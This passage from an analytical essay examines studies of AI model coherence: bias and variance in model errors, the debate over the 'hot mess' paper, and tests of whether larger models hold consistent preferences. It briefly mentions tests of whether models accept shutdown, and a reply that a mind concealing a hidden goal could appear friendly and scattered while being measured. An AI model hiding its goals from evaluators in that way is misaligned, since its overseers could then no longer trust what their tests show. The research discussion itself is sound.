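Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein, Hägele and others used measurements instead of opinions. They gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the models' errors into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes.

Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and the code passes a certain test in 24 of the attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.8. The squared bias is the squared distance between that average and a perfect 1, which is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance is the average squared distance between the attempts and their own average, which is (24 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²)/30 = 0.16. These add up to the total error:

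Error = Bias² + Variance = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

Hägele and colleagues then divide the variance by the total error and call the result error-incoherence. Here it is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. A model that failed the same way every time would score 0%.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions such as whether a model would accept being shut down. In most cases, each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a formula based on the probabilities the models gave each answer, but they report that other formulas gave similar results.

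#### Longer reasoning

Their firmest result is that variance made up a larger share of the errors on questions where the models reasoned for longer, and on repairs that took more actions. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different reply almost every time.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

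*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for several. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that random deviations pile up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. But consistent errors pile up too, and faster if nothing else is going on. Someone walking might drift 2 millimetres to the left with every step and also wobble at random by about a centimetre. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 4 square centimetres and the variance is 10, so variance makes up 71% of the error. After 100 steps, they are 400 and 100, and variance makes up only 20%. So accumulation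 alone doesn't explain the result on length. There must be some other effect, such as early wobbles that send later steps off in a new direction.

Correction does help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. If the squared bias were 0.05 and the variance 0.16, averaging groups of eight would cut the variance to 0.02 and its share of the error from 76% to 29%. Nell could use this method on her accounts by adding them up eight times and averaging the totals. She can't use it to decide whether to sell a box of cherries, because once she has sold the box she can't try again.

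#### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues describe this second trend as noisy.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in very small models that they trained themselves, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers. These models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

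"Variance" has a slightly different meaning in this experiment, however. The models made no random choices, so each would always take the same step from the same place. Variance here is how widely the models' final positions were scattered after starting from 4,096 different points.

### When improvement looks like incoherence

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and its successor has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80% because bias falls much more than variance, from 0.30 to 0.02.

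With a single test that code either passes or fails, the effect is complete. The share of the error that comes from variance is then always equal to the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

So a model that gets better on a test like this without becoming perfect must also become more "incoherent". The relation is looser over many tests, because a model may always pass some and always fail others. Hägele and colleagues know that the share can rise as errors become rarer, but they chose it to learn what kind of errors remain, however many there are.

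This makes error-incoherence a poor guide to whether growth removes flaws. Total error is closer to counting-down coherence, and it fell as the models grew. Error-incoherence also compares attempts at a single task, so it doesn't measure how well work on different tasks fits together, which is where Google seems to have got worse.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (by RobertM) supports this objection with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error comes from variance, but it rarely errs. RobertM also argues that the hot mess paper's summary emphasised the wrong results, because coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. In another family of models, Gemma 3, the errors became more consistent on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group.

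Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He finds that greater intelligence clearly went with more incoherence in two of three settings, but one of those is his own survey and the other is the experiment with tiny models. He agrees that the relationship was mixed in the third setting, which used ordinary language models. He apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper, and in the revised version Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

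He still argues that if an almost perfect model's rare failures are random, at least it won't pursue the same wrong goal every time. One commenter thinks this matters because a very capable mind with a fixed goal that its makers didn't intend would fail in the same direction repeatedly. If it instead picked a new goal every day, it would keep undoing its own work, and it would be hard to see how it could be so capable. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a mind isn't competently pursuing a hidden goal. RobertM answers that a mind hiding its goal could look friendly and scattered for as long as anyone was measuring it.

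Another commenter points out that unpredictability is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose randomly, giving each move a one-in-three chance. If an examiner decided that "rock" was the correct answer, the perfect player's answers would have high variance. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks with a definite right answer, but many of the interactions between agents described earlier don't have one.

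They tested models from the summer of 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the mixture of errors may have changed too.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between pairs of them by replying with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and swapped the order of the options, so that any tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

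They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. Because models don't always answer the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the average, σ² is the variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 2, a goldfish has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the closer the model comes to having one scale for everything.

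The fit improved with model size. Larger models also gave firmer answers and had fewer circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues picked sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, or the reverse. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. A model that chose at random between each pair would have a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

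This is the most direct evidence here that one kind of counting-down coherence grows with capability. It doesn't conflict with the mixed results of Hägele and colleagues, because an agent can value things consistently and still make different mistakes from one occasion to the next.

The evidence is also about what models say. Choi and colleagues' participants divided tokens, but a model that says it prefers a parrot doesn't receive one. To know that the preference affects what the model does, we'd need to see it give something up to get the parrot.

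The form of the question also matters, because a model that can only answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat firm answers as a sign that the model can compare the outcomes. But a model that wavers could be indifferent, have a preferential gap or be reacting to the wording. Adding a dollar to one option would help to distinguish indifference from a gap.

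Averaging over both orders can also hide a flaw. Suppose a model chooses whichever of the parrot and the goldfish comes first. On average it chooses each 50% of the time, which looks like indifference. But a customer who controlled the order of the options could move the model from one to the other as often as he liked, and might be able to charge it for each swap.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reason to worry about this kind of instability. It found that the cultural values language models expressed varied a lot with how researchers presented the questions. This doesn't refute the result on circles, because a model's answers could form a consistent ranking under each way of asking. But if the ranking changes with the wording, the model has many rankings, and someone who controls the wording can choose which one it uses.

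### Fewer circles, or a smaller share of them?

Even a rate below 1% can leave many circles, because 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three. If half a percent of those sets were circular, there would be about 100,000 circles.

The number of circles also depends on how many outcomes a mind can consider. Suppose a more capable model considers 1,000 outcomes instead of 500 and has half the rate of circles. It has about eight times as many sets of three outcomes, so it has about four times as many circles. Mazeika and colleagues used the same 500 outcomes for every model, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out this effect.

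We also can't tell from such figures where the trend is going. Suppose the rate in four successive models was 8%, 4.5%, 2.8% and 1.9%. It might be heading for zero, or it might be halving its distance from a floor of 1%. With a little noise in the measurements, both would fit. By contrast, a model that gets nearly every question right on a multiple-choice test is near a limit, but only because the test has a maximum score.

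These studies compared richer people with poorer ones, companies with animals, and large models with separately trained small ones. None of them followed a single mind as it grew, or observed one approaching a limit of its own. To see whether growth itself makes a mind more coherent, researchers would have to test the same mind repeatedly as it learned, and keep adding questions about things it had just begun to care about.
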